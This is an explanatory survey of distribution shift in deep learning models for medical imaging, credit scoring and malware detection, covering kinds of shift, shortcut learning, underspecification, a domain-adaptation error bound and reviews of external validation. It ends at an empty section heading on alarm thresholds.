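# Distribution shift and robustness of narrowly trained deep learning models in finance, healthcare and cybersecurity

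## What is distribution shift, and when is a training set narrow?

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the data used to train a predictive model and the distribution of the data it is later applied to. Training fits a statistical relation between inputs (a scan, a borrower's record, the code of an app) and an outcome (disease, default, malware). People usually justify trusting that relation on new cases by assuming that the new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones, but in hospitals, banks and computer networks they often do not. The problem affects both deep learning models, which are neural networks with many layers, and simpler models. Much of the evidence in finance and cybersecurity comes from boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees.

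*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a deep learning system, trained at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, that reads three-dimensional retinal scans and recommends how urgently a specialist should see the patient. It erred on 55 of 997 patients, or 5.5%, about as often as the two best of the eight clinicians compared with it. On scans of 116 patients from another manufacturer's machine in the same hospital group, the error rate was 46.6%. The part of the system that labels tissue had marked retinal layers that were not there. After the researchers retrained that part with 152 extra scans, the system erred on 4 of the 116. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) still lists hardware differences and software updates among the things that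 impair medical imaging models.

A recession has a similar effect on a credit model. Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, a single-author preprint, used boosted trees to predict which borrowers in the archive of Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, would fall at least 90 days behind within a two-year window. The share who did rose from 1.3% for loans made in 2004 to 9.8% for loans made in 2007. When the training and test loans were both drawn at random from 2004 to 2010, the model had an AUC of 0.885. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case, here a defaulter, above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance. When the model was trained on loans from 2005 or earlier and tested on loans from 2007 to 2009, the AUC was 0.857. The ranking of borrowers was only slightly worse, even though default had become about seven times as common.

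Malware detectors become outdated quickly. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) trained a classifier on one year of Android apps, and within six months its F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are correct and the share of malware that is detected. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) ran a longer test on about a million apps. Their neural network, trained on apps from 2013 and 2014, averaged 97 out of 100 on held-out months from those years and 57 on apps from 2016 and 2017, though the later scores varied very widely.

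### Covariate, label and concept shift

Call the distribution behind the training data the source, $P_S$, and the distribution behind the data in use the target, $P_T$. Both are joint distributions over inputs X and outcomes Y, and shift means that they differ. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting a joint distribution:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y\mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y)$$

The first factorization multiplies the probability of seeing a given kind of patient by the probability that such a patient has the disease. The second multiplies the probability of an outcome by the probability of seeing that kind of patient among those with the outcome. The named kinds of shift occur when one factor changes while another stays the same.

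Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while the relation of outcome to input, P(Y|X), stays the same. Butler and colleagues give the example of a model trained on younger patients and used on older ones. A lender that opens an online channel may get applicants with shorter credit histories who repay as reliably as similar applicants did before. An office that starts using video calls sends new kinds of harmless traffic past its intrusion detector. A model may do worse on the new inputs even though the relation has not changed, because it approximates that relation well only where it had training data, and the new inputs may lie elsewhere.

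In the second factorization, label shift is a change in P(Y), the frequency of each outcome, while P(X|Y), what each outcome looks like, stays the same. For example, a disease may be more common at one hospital than at another but cause the same symptoms at both. The sevenfold rise in mortgage defaults would also be label shift if the defaulters of 2007 had looked just like those of 2004, which is doubtful. Malware researchers can create label shift through how they assemble their data. Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of malicious and benign apps, while an earlier benchmark had nine benign apps for every malicious one. A detector trained on one mix and used on the other faces label shift even if no app has changed.

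Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), so that the same input now goes with a different outcome. When physicians replaced the Sepsis-2 criteria with Sepsis-3, which are based on organ failure rather than inflammation, some patients' labels changed even though their condition had not. In finance, *A Spatio-Temporal Machine Learning Model for Mortgage Credit Risk* (2024) reports that the accuracy of every default model it compared fell suddenly in 2020, and attributes the fall to lockdowns, which led people to default for different reasons than in normal times or in 2008. Lockdowns may be only part of the explanation. Tan points out that US forbearance rules also changed how lenders recorded distress, so the label "default" did not mean quite the same thing as before. In security, attackers can cause the shift deliberately. According to *Trident* (2026), malware developers often submit early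 versions to public scanning services and rework the code until no scanner flags it. Features that used to go with harmless apps then go with malware.

Label shift can look like a case of concept shift because, when P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) does not, P(Y|X) must also change by Bayes' theorem. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) separates the two by using "concept shift" only when both P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) change. The distinction is useful because anyone who knows the new outcome frequencies can correct for label shift with a short formula. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes concept shift as generally hard to adapt to, since the relation between X and Y has changed in an unknown way.

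Real shifts usually mix these kinds. Butler and colleagues judge mixtures more common than not in healthcare, and explain that when an unmeasured factor influences both inputs and outcomes, a change in that factor alone moves P(X), P(Y) and P(Y|X) together. The scanner at Moorfields fits none of the three kinds neatly, because the same disease produced a different picture while the frequency of disease may have stayed the same. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) shows that, under its assumptions, nobody can tell covariate shift from label shift by the data alone, so one also has to know something about how the data arose.

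Drift is distribution shift that unfolds over time. It can be gradual, recurring or abrupt. The Covid-19 pandemic was an abrupt case. In a Bank of England survey of 32 UK banks in August 2020, over a third said the pandemic had hurt the performance of their machine learning models, according to Central Banking's *Covid-19 highlighted machine learning model limits*. Security researchers call all drift "concept drift", whichever factor changes. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026), for instance, applies the term to any change in the statistical properties of data over time. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey by Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), uses "concept shift" more narrowly, for the appearance of new classes, such as a fox among photographs of cats and dogs.

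### Narrow training sets

A training set is narrow when it comes from few sites, groups of people, periods or collection methods, however many records it holds. De Fauw and colleagues trained the part of their system that recommends referrals on 14,884 scans from 7,621 patients with a wide range of diseases. The set was still narrow with respect to the second scanner, because all the scans came from one type of scanner.

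A mortgage dataset can also be large but narrow. Tan took every tenth loan from 2004 to 2010 and had 1.04 million usable ones, so the full archive for those years must hold about ten million. Yet the loans available for training, those made through 2005, came with unemployment between 4.4% and 5.6% and rising house prices. The crisis brought 10% unemployment and a 13% fall in house prices in one year, conditions that even ten times as many loans from 2005 would not have included.

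Collection methods are easier to overlook. A hospital record contains only the tests that someone chose to order, and *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues, 2025) notes that these choices differ between hospitals and regions. The paper uses weekday and weekend admissions to intensive care as a natural experiment to study this problem. A training set of weekday records can therefore be narrow for weekend patients, even if it covers many years at a large hospital.

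The irrelevance of sheer size also has a mathematical side. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, bound the excess loss on the target for a model trained in the ordinary way, by minimizing average loss on n source records:

$$\text{excess loss on the target} \;\le\; L\cdot d(P_S,P_T) + C_n$$

d is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn the source into the target. L limits how fast the loss can change as a data point moves. $C_n$ collects the remaining terms, including sampling error, which shrinks with more records. The first term does not depend on n, so a larger sample from the same source does not change it. This is an upper limit, and a given model may do much better. But Li and colleagues also construct a case in which the loss grows in proportion to the distance,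 so no general argument can remove the term.

A test on randomly held-out records from a narrow set has the same gaps as the training data, so it cannot reveal them. It also cannot reveal a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data but not in use. External validation and out-of-time tests can reveal both problems. External validation tests a model on data from an institution or population that played no part in its development. The test on the second scanner at Moorfields was demanding, but it was not external validation because the patients came from the same hospital group. An out-of-time test uses records later than every record in the training set. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) explains that credit analysts test out of time because a bank develops a model on a fixed window of data and then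 uses it with little change for a long period. All three models in that paper had a somewhat lower AUC on later borrowers, and their ranking stayed the same.

### Why a good AUC can hide useless alarms

Suppose a test for some disease has a sensitivity of 90%, so that it flags 90 of every 100 sick people, and a specificity of 90%, so that it clears 90 of every 100 healthy ones. Its developers validate it in a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the disease. General practitioners then adopt it for patients of whom 2% do. Per 1,000 patients:

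| | Clinic (20% sick) | General practice (2% sick) |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 200 | 20 |
| Sick and flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Healthy patients | 800 | 980 |
| Healthy but flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Flagged patients who are sick | 180 of 260 = 69% | 18 of 116 = 16% |

The last row is the positive predictive value, and it is what a doctor who looks at an alarm cares about. In the clinic about two alarms in three are right. In general practice about five in six are false, although the test treats each sick and each healthy person exactly as before. This is pure label shift. (A real move of this kind would probably be worse, because patients in primary care tend to be at an earlier stage of disease, and the sensitivity might drop too.)

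The AUC, however, is 0.90 in both the clinic and general practice. It is the probability that the test ranks a randomly chosen sick person above a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. The test flags the sick person and clears the healthy one with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and gives both the same result with probability 0.18, so the AUC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. The relative size of the two groups does not affect it, because the calculation always compares one person from each.

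The change in prevalence does affect calibration. A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 69% of patients with a predicted risk of 69% are sick. A model that assigns this risk to every flagged patient is calibrated in the clinic but overstates the risk more than fourfold in general practice. If the new prevalence is known, Bayes' theorem can correct the predictions, a procedure that *Shift Happens* calls the prior probability adjuster. The odds of disease among all patients fall from 200:800 in the clinic to 20:980 in general practice, which means they are multiplied by about 0.082. Multiplying the odds for a flagged patient, 180:80 or 2.25, by the same factor gives about 0.18, which is a probability of about 16%. This correction makes the probabilities accurate again, but the doctor still gets about five false alarms for every true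 one.

A similar separation between ranking and level appeared in US consumer credit. *Predicting Consumer Default* (2019) found that a deep learning model ranked borrowers about as well in 2007–2009 as in other years, but actual default rates at the height of the recession were somewhat higher than it predicted. A conventional credit score is designed only to rank borrowers relative to one another, so it cannot predict the default rate, and its ranking got worse in those years.

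A detector can also fail by missing malware. Haque and colleagues trained boosted trees on Android apps from 2012 in an older dataset, API Graph. Between the test apps of 2013 and those of 2014, the share of malware that the detector missed rose from 22% to 48%, although the AUC fell only from 99% to 96%. The AUC averages over all possible alarm thresholds, but a detector in use has only one. More of the newer malware presumably scored below that threshold while mostly still scoring above benign apps.

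### Worst-case changes

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, within a stated limit, to make the model err. For an image, a common limit is that no pixel may change by more than a small amount ε, so that a doctor would see the same scan. Within the limit, the attacker looks for the alteration that increases the model's error the most. In practice, attackers also face other limits. For example, altered malware still has to run.

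Adversarial training builds that search into the fitting of the model:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_S}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, f its output, ℓ the loss and δ the alteration to the input x. The developer minimizes the expected loss on the worst version of x that the limit on δ allows, rather than on x itself as in ordinary training. In each round, an algorithm takes a batch of training inputs and moves each one a few small steps in the direction that raises the loss, pulling it back whenever it passes the limit. It then updates θ on the altered inputs. For a neural network, the search for δ finds one that gives a high loss, but not necessarily the highest.

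Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. If a detector classifies 970 of 1,000 files correctly, and still gets 600 of those right after the attack, its clean accuracy is 97% and its robust accuracy is 60%. Robust accuracy means little unless the attack and its limit, ε, are also reported, because a weaker attack or a smaller ε will raise it.

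Natural shift differs from adversarial perturbation in three ways. Nobody selects it to hurt the model, so it may do no harm. Its size has no limit, so a new scanner can change every pixel by far more than ε. It also tends to move many records together, whereas an attacker tailors δ to each input. Li and colleagues draw a related distinction between a model's worst loss over all distributions within some radius of the source and its loss on one given target. A model can do well on the first measure and badly on the second if the target lies outside the radius, but widening the radius makes the model too cautious and lowers its performance. Malware drift falls between natural and adversarial shift because it is partly caused by people trying to evade detectors.

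The adversarial training objective is still an average over $P_S$. Adversarial training on scans from one make of machine prepares a model for small alterations to scans from that make, but how it affects performance on scans from another make has to be tested separately.

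## Why can a model pass its test and fail in use?

Ordinary training sets a model's parameters so that the average loss on the n training records is as small as possible:

$$\hat R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

This is empirical risk minimization. Tamang and colleagues give the usual justification, which is that as n grows, the average loss over the sample approaches the expected loss over the distribution the sample came from. The formula involves only that distribution, the source, and doesn't account for why a feature is associated with the outcome. Training therefore favors any feature that lowers the average loss, whether it is a sign of disease or of where the patient was scanned.

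### A model that recognizes only the hospital

Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 images. The first is a referral center where 40% of patients have the disease, and the second is a general hospital where 5% do. Each hospital stamps a different mark in the corner of its images. A model that uses only the stamp would predict a 40% risk for every image from the first hospital and a 5% risk for every image from the second.

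| | First hospital | Second hospital | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick | 400 | 50 | 450 |
| Healthy | 600 | 950 | 1,550 |
| Predicted risk | 40% | 5% | |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

If the higher score counts as an alarm, the model flags 400 of the 450 sick patients, a true-positive rate of 0.89, and 600 of the 1,550 healthy ones, a false-positive rate of 0.39. Because the model gives only two scores, its AUC on the pooled data is the average of the true-positive rate and one minus the false-positive rate, or (0.89 + 0.61)/2 = 0.75. Its predictions are also perfectly calibrated on the pooled data. Within either hospital, however, every patient gets the same score, so the AUC is 0.5.

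Training would readily produce this model because using the stamp lowers the average log loss, the usual loss for classification. A model that predicted the overall rate of 22.5% for every patient would have a loss of 0.53, compared with 0.44 for the model that uses the stamp.

A real model would probably combine the stamp with something medical. If 70% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones at both hospitals show a certain shadow, a model that uses only the shadow has an AUC of 0.70 everywhere. A model that combines shadow and stamp by Bayes' theorem reaches 0.83 on the pooled test, but still only 0.70 within each hospital. A developer who compares the two on the pooled test will choose the one that uses the stamp. At a third hospital with a single stamp of its own, that model's AUC would fall to 0.70. If half the machines there printed the first hospital's stamp and half the second's,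 regardless of who was sick, its AUC would be 0.60, lower than the 0.70 of the model that uses only the shadow.

### Shortcuts

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave the first general account of shortcuts in deep learning, which are rules that work on the test data but fail under other conditions. They point out that researchers had long known special cases under names such as dataset bias. One of their examples is a pneumonia classifier that identified hospitals by a metal token on the X-ray.

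They define a shortcut as a decision rule that fits the training data and works on randomly held-out data, but is not the rule the developer intended. A rule that fits the training data but fails on the held-out data is overfitted, because it relies on accidents of the training sample. Any number of shortcuts can pass both tests alongside the intended rule, so telling them apart requires data that differ systematically from the training data.

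Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes, it did no better than chance, because it had learned their positions. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in those pictures favored shape over position or pixel count, and only someone who knows what "star" and "moon" mean would call shape the right answer.

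The rule a network learns depends partly on its design and its loss function. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position, could not have used this shortcut. Log loss provides little signal for further learning once a network has a simple feature that predicts well. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, also tends toward simple functions, and some networks have based their decisions on a single pixel.

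More data of the same kind seldom removes a shortcut or fills other gaps in a narrow training set. Ten times as many images from the same two hospitals would leave every proportion in the table above unchanged.

### Underspecification

In the two-hospital example, the most accurate model on the source data has to use the stamp, because the stamp carries information there. Models can also fail when the source data do not require a shortcut. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out source data. If those models behave differently elsewhere, the behavior the user gets depends on something arbitrary, such as the random numbers that set the network's initial weights.

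Their simplest illustration is an epidemic. Let β be the rate at which an infected person infects others and D the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so case counts can be used to estimate only that difference. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 grows by 0.2 per day, and so does one with β = 0.7 and D = 2, so both fit the early data equally well. But in the standard model of an epidemic, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 5% in the second. A clinical study of how long patients stay infectious would distinguish the two, but more early case counts would not.

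To test deep networks for underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues retrained the same model several times, changing only the random seed or one small component. They checked that the models scored almost the same on held-out source data, then ran a stress test, which uses data changed in some way that matters in practice. They looked for scores that varied more between models on the stress test than on the held-out data. A fall in the average score would not show underspecification, since every model might share the same defect.

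In one experiment, 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, differed only in the random seed used in training. Their accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A larger network, first trained on 300 million other images, was much more accurate on the altered photographs, but its spread there was also wider. On photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, a more natural kind of shift, the spread was only two to five times that on the ordinary test.

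The medical cases varied in strength:

- **Eye disease.** Ten models for detecting diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that damages the retina, differed only in the starting weights for the last stage of training. Their AUCs varied more on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the 3,712 images of the standard test (one-sided p = 0.007). Two of the models had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types and clearly different calibration on the new one.
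- **Skin conditions.** Ten models varied more in accuracy within some skin types than overall. For three of the four skin types tested, sampling noise could explain the variation. The fourth had a p-value of 0.03, which is weak evidence after four tests, and D'Amour and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.
- **Kidney injury.** Fifteen recurrent networks, which process a patient's record step by step, predicted acute kidney injury from the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Doctors diagnose the condition from creatinine, a substance in the blood that most patients have measured in the morning. Patients who worry their doctors have extra measurements at other hours. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and deleted blood tests that the diagnosis does not need, the models did worse and their scores spread out. Two networks that differed only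 in the seed mostly changed their decisions for different patients and times.

In a preliminary experiment in the kidney case, a model trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test. Relying on the time of day therefore didn't help the other models on the source data, and it could have done harm at a hospital with a different routine. How much harm is unknown, because the researchers altered existing records and did not test the models at another hospital.

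Underspecification affects linear models as well as deep learning models. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Many variants almost always occur together, so a model can use one in place of another and fit the data about as well. The models performed similarly on British participants in the UK Biobank, a large health database, but their performance varied much more on non-British participants. The rank correlation between the models' scores on the two groups was 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order, so the British scores were almost no help in choosing a model for non-British participants.

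Later work supports the main claim and narrows it. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained an image classifier 60,000 times with different seeds. The best run scored 1.4 percentage points higher than the worst, but nearly all of that difference was luck with particular test images. When he split the test set in two, the quarter of runs that did best on one half averaged only 0.02 points above the mean of all runs on the other. When the test distribution differed from the training distribution, however, the differences between runs were large and real. A developer who trains many copies and keeps the one with the best held-out score therefore gains almost nothing on the source and may still get a copy that does badly on the target.

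The same variation between seeds makes published comparisons less certain. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), a workshop paper on medical imaging, builds on an earlier estimate that 86% of papers on image classification had more than a 5% probability of falsely claiming that their model beat another. Its simulations add variation between seeds to that calculation, and such a claim then needs more evidence. The paper describes the work as preliminary.

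### A bound on the error in a new setting

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what would have to be true for a model trained on the source to do well on the target. Let $\mathcal H$ be the class of models that a developer could end up with, such as all settings of the weights of one network. For a yes-or-no prediction, every model h in that class satisfies

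$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)\;+\;\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}\big(P_S(X),P_T(X)\big)\;+\;\lambda$$

where $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ are the model's error rates on the source and the target. A test on held-out source data estimates $\varepsilon_S(h)$.

The divergence $d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$ measures how much the source and target input distributions differ, counting only differences that affect how often two models in the class disagree. If two models disagree on 2% of source inputs and 30% of target inputs, the gap is 0.28. The divergence is twice the largest such gap over all pairs of models in the class.

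The last term, λ, belongs to the best joint model, h*, which is the one with the smallest sum of source and target errors. λ is that sum:

$$\lambda=\min_{h'\in\mathcal H}\big[\varepsilon_S(h')+\varepsilon_T(h')\big]$$

If λ is large, no model in the class does well in both places, and training on the source alone offers little hope.

The proof starts with the target, where h can be wrong only if h* is wrong or the two disagree. The error of h there is therefore at most $\varepsilon_T(h^*)$ plus their rate of disagreement. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on the source by at most half the divergence, by the definition of the divergence. They can disagree on the source only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most $\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_S(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

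Estimating the divergence requires inputs from the target but no outcomes. A developer can label every source record 0 and every target record 1 and train a classifier to tell them apart. The more accurate that classifier, the larger the divergence. (The exact calculation is usually too hard, so in practice this gives an approximation.)

λ contains $\varepsilon_T$, and nobody can compute an error rate without knowing the right answers. Imagine two target hospitals whose images have exactly the same distribution as the source. At one of them each image means what it meant before, and at the other every diagnosis is reversed. A model that is perfect on the source makes no errors at the first and nothing but errors at the second. Source error and divergence are zero in both cases, so unlabeled images cannot distinguish them. The whole difference is in λ, which is 0 at the first hospital and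 1 at the second.

Butler and colleagues describe a hypothetical sepsis model that passes cross-validation at its own hospital but fails at another. Investigators see that the inputs differ and apply importance weighting, which gives more weight to patients from the original hospital who resemble those at the new one. This hardly helps, because the hospitals use different monitors. The same patient produces different readings at each, so the relation between readings and sepsis has changed, and the measurements need to be recalibrated. Comparing the inputs showed the investigators that something had changed, but not that weighting was the wrong response.

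The bound is more useful for explaining what can go wrong than for predicting losses. If a classifier in the relevant class can separate source from target perfectly, as a stamp in the corner of the images may allow, half the divergence is 1. The bound then guarantees nothing, even if the model ignores the stamp, because an error rate can't exceed 1 anyway. Estimating the divergence from a finite sample also adds an error term that grows with the flexibility of the class. For a deep network with more parameters than there are records, that term alone will usually exceed 1.

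### What a random split measures

A test on randomly held-out records estimates $\varepsilon_S(h)$ but gives no information about the divergence or λ, because the records come from the source. After a random split of the two hospitals' images, about 40% of the first hospital's patients and 5% of the second's are sick in both the training and test sets, so the stamp predicts sickness as well in the test as in training. Cross-validation repeats the split several times and averages the results, which only makes the estimate of source error more precise. A random split also cannot distinguish between the models that an underspecified procedure might return, because those models are defined by their equal scores on such a split.

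External validation and out-of-time tests can reveal some of these failures because they split the records where change is expected. If the model in the example trains only on images from the first hospital, which all bear the same stamp, the stamp cannot help it tell them apart. But each test covers only one kind of change. D'Amour and colleagues found that their image classifiers' results on one kind of corruption were a poor guide to their results on another, so a model that does well with a new camera may still fail with a new group of patients.

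### Flexible networks and simple models

A logistic regression on ten measurements can use only the information in those measurements. A deep network trained on raw pixels builds its own features, which may include a scanner's noise pattern or a texture too fine for a person to see. It can also combine many cues that are each too weak for a simple model to pick up. A flexible network therefore has more possible shortcuts, but its performance will not necessarily drop more when the data change.

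The bound of Ben-David and colleagues does not settle whether a larger class of models will transfer better. Enlarging the class can only raise the divergence, because more pairs of models might disagree, but it can only lower λ, because there are more candidates for a model that works on both the training data and the data met in use. A model too simple to represent the disease may do poorly on both.

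Whether a small or a large network loses more accuracy under distribution shift can depend on how it was trained. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, compared a network of about 370,000 parameters with a ResNet-50 of about 25 million. They trained both to read handwritten digits with no noise or very little, and tested them at ten levels of noise. For each training method, they took the three models that did best at the fourth level and tested them at the fifth. With ordinary training, the small network's accuracy fell from 78% to 48% and the large one's from 97% to 84%. With a version of mixup, a method that trains on blends of images, the small network's accuracy fell from 93% to 84% and the large one's from 85% to 49%.

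Both small networks were highly accurate on clean digits. The ordinary one relied on local details, which predict well in clean images but are the first thing noise destroys. The other, trained with a method meant to help it work in new domains, relied more on the overall shape. Adding noise to digits is very different from moving to a new hospital or entering a recession, but the experiment shows that a network's size alone does not determine how much accuracy it loses.

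## What happens when a medical model meets new hospitals, patients and years?

A deep learning model for medical images usually does somewhat worse at hospitals that supplied none of its training data. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, reviewed 83 studies from 2015 to early 2021 that tested diagnostic algorithms on data from the original source and on outside data. Of the 86 algorithms in those studies, 70 (81%) did worse on the outside data. Performance fell by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 42 of them, and by at least 0.10 for 21. A drop in AUC from 0.90 to 0.80, for example, means that a model misranks one in five pairs of a sick and a healthy patient instead of one in ten.

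These counts are only a rough guide. The studies covered different diseases and used different performance measures, so Yu and colleagues could not combine them into one average. The outside datasets were typically smaller, which makes any single drop less certain. Yu and colleagues also advise caution about algorithms that did better on outside data, because the test set may have been unrepresentative or information about the test cases may have leaked into training. Publication bias could also hide losses if developers are less willing to publish bad external results. Yu and colleagues found no study features associated with larger losses, so hospitals cannot use the review to predict which algorithms will lose the most performance.

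An earlier survey, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, found similar results. It reviewed 535 deep learning papers from 2015 to 2019, 77 of which allowed a direct comparison between performance on internal and outside data. Performance was 6% lower on outside data on average, but individual results ranged from a 4% gain to a 44% loss.

Newer reviews disagree about the size of the loss, partly because they cover different diseases. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found only six eligible studies of CT and MRI models, with a median drop in AUC of about 0.03. Only four of the six report AUC for both internal and external tests, so another study or two could easily change that median. *Artificial intelligence in transarterial chemoembolization for hepatocellular carcinoma* covers models that predict how liver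 tumors will respond to a treatment delivered through an artery. It cites a meta-analysis with a pooled AUC of 0.89 in internal tests and 0.81 in external ones.

The gap between internal and external test results shows little sign of closing. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer* found that AUCs in internal tests rose slightly between 2019 and 2026, while AUCs in external tests fell. The most common algorithms were logistic regression and boosted trees, so this is weak evidence about deep networks. The later external tests may also have been harder.

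Some reviews find that models perform about as well, on average, in studies with external validation as in studies without it. In *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus*, pooled sensitivity was 0.92 in studies with only internal validation and 0.90 in those with external validation. But the 95% prediction interval for the external studies, the range where another such study's result would probably fall, runs from 0.32 to 0.99. The average is therefore a poor guide to how well the particular model a hospital is about to install will work. *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning*, a meta-analysis on the eye disease age-related macular degeneration, also found similar accuracy with and without external validation. Both reviews compare different models, so neither measures how a single model's performance changes when it moves to a new setting.

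Many medical models have never been tested externally. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression* found that the 13 models based on MRI had the highest median AUC in internal tests, 0.85, but none had been tested externally. External validation is more common in brain imaging, where 75.8% of studies reported it, according to *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* However, many of those studies used data from nearby institutions or similar processing pipelines, and such tests can miss most of the differences a model would meet elsewhere.

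### Breast masses at Duke and Emory

Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, tested three networks that had learned from the same 516 images from Duke University's hospitals. On 103 images from 58 patients at Emory University, all three were worse at telling malignant masses from benign ones. The AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.74 for a network called IAIA-BL, from 0.88 to 0.69 for its predecessor ProtoPNet, and from 0.88 to 0.80 for VGG-16, a standard image classifier. The average drop was 0.12. For each network, however, the confidence intervals at the two sites overlap, so chance could account for a good part of any single drop. (One passage of the paper gives IAIA-BL's AUC at Emory as 0.84, with the same interval as at Duke. That looks like a copying error, but if it were right the average drop would be 0.09.)

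IAIA-BL's design should have protected it from one kind of shortcut. It classifies the edge of the mass by comparing it with examples from the training set, then uses logistic regression to predict cancer from the result. A spiky edge raises the prediction and a smooth one lowers it. For 15 of the training images, radiologists had marked the edge of the mass pixel by pixel, and training penalized the network for responding strongly to anything outside the marks. The penalty worked. At Duke, 94% of the network's strong responses fell inside the box that a radiologist had drawn around the mass, compared with 100% at Emory and 92% on a third set of images, from the software vendor iCAD.

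Moffett and colleagues conclude that shortcuts in the background cannot explain why IAIA-BL did worse on the Emory images. Its performance still fell about as much as that of VGG-16, which wasn't trained to focus on the mass. That focus may not be enough, because a different machine also changes how the mass itself appears. GE machines produced about 80% of the Duke test images, while all of the Emory images came from Hologic machines and went through proprietary processing. Emory's boxes around the masses were also looser, which made it easier for the network's responses to fall inside them.

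The networks did much worse at classifying the edges of the masses, and IAIA-BL's average AUC on that task fell from 0.95 to 0.63. Some of the apparent loss is concept shift caused by a change of annotator. One radiologist had labeled both the training and test images at Duke, whereas several had labeled those at Emory, and radiologists agree only moderately about edges. The cancer labels came from biopsies at every site, so the smaller drops in malignancy AUC are more trustworthy. Malignancy AUC is uninformative on the iCAD images because 447 of the 449 masses were malignant.

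A study of prostate MRI isolates the effect of equipment better. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study used 5,478 examinations from 13 European centers, and that models trained on one manufacturer's scanners or one scanning protocol lost an average of 0.05 in AUC when tested on another.

Shortcuts can also come from the hospital as a whole. The pneumonia classifier that recognized hospitals by a metal token on the X-ray comes from a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues. It did well in internal validation, but its performance differed greatly between hospitals, according to *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026).

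Simpler models can also fail on new data. *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification* compared nine deep networks with two older classifiers, a support vector machine and a random forest, on heart sound recordings. The networks had AUCs between about 0.82 and 0.90 in internal tests, but their external results differed sharply. The older classifiers scored 0.67 and 0.69 internally and fell to about 0.31 and 0.32 on one of the external datasets. An AUC that far below 0.5 means they usually ranked a recording with a murmur below one without. Reversing their predictions would have restored roughly the original AUC, which suggests that some feature associated with murmurs in the first dataset was associated with their absence in the other.

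The Epic sepsis model is probably the most widely used model with a poor external record. It runs inside the hospital record software of the US company Epic and is not a deep network. Wong and colleagues published an external validation in 2021, after hospitals had widely adopted the model. According to Kopanitsa, outside evaluations found poor discrimination and poor calibration in routine use. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* uses a commercial sepsis model that got worse at new institutions to illustrate how rarely developers validate such tools prospectively in independent settings.

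### When the alarm threshold no longer fits

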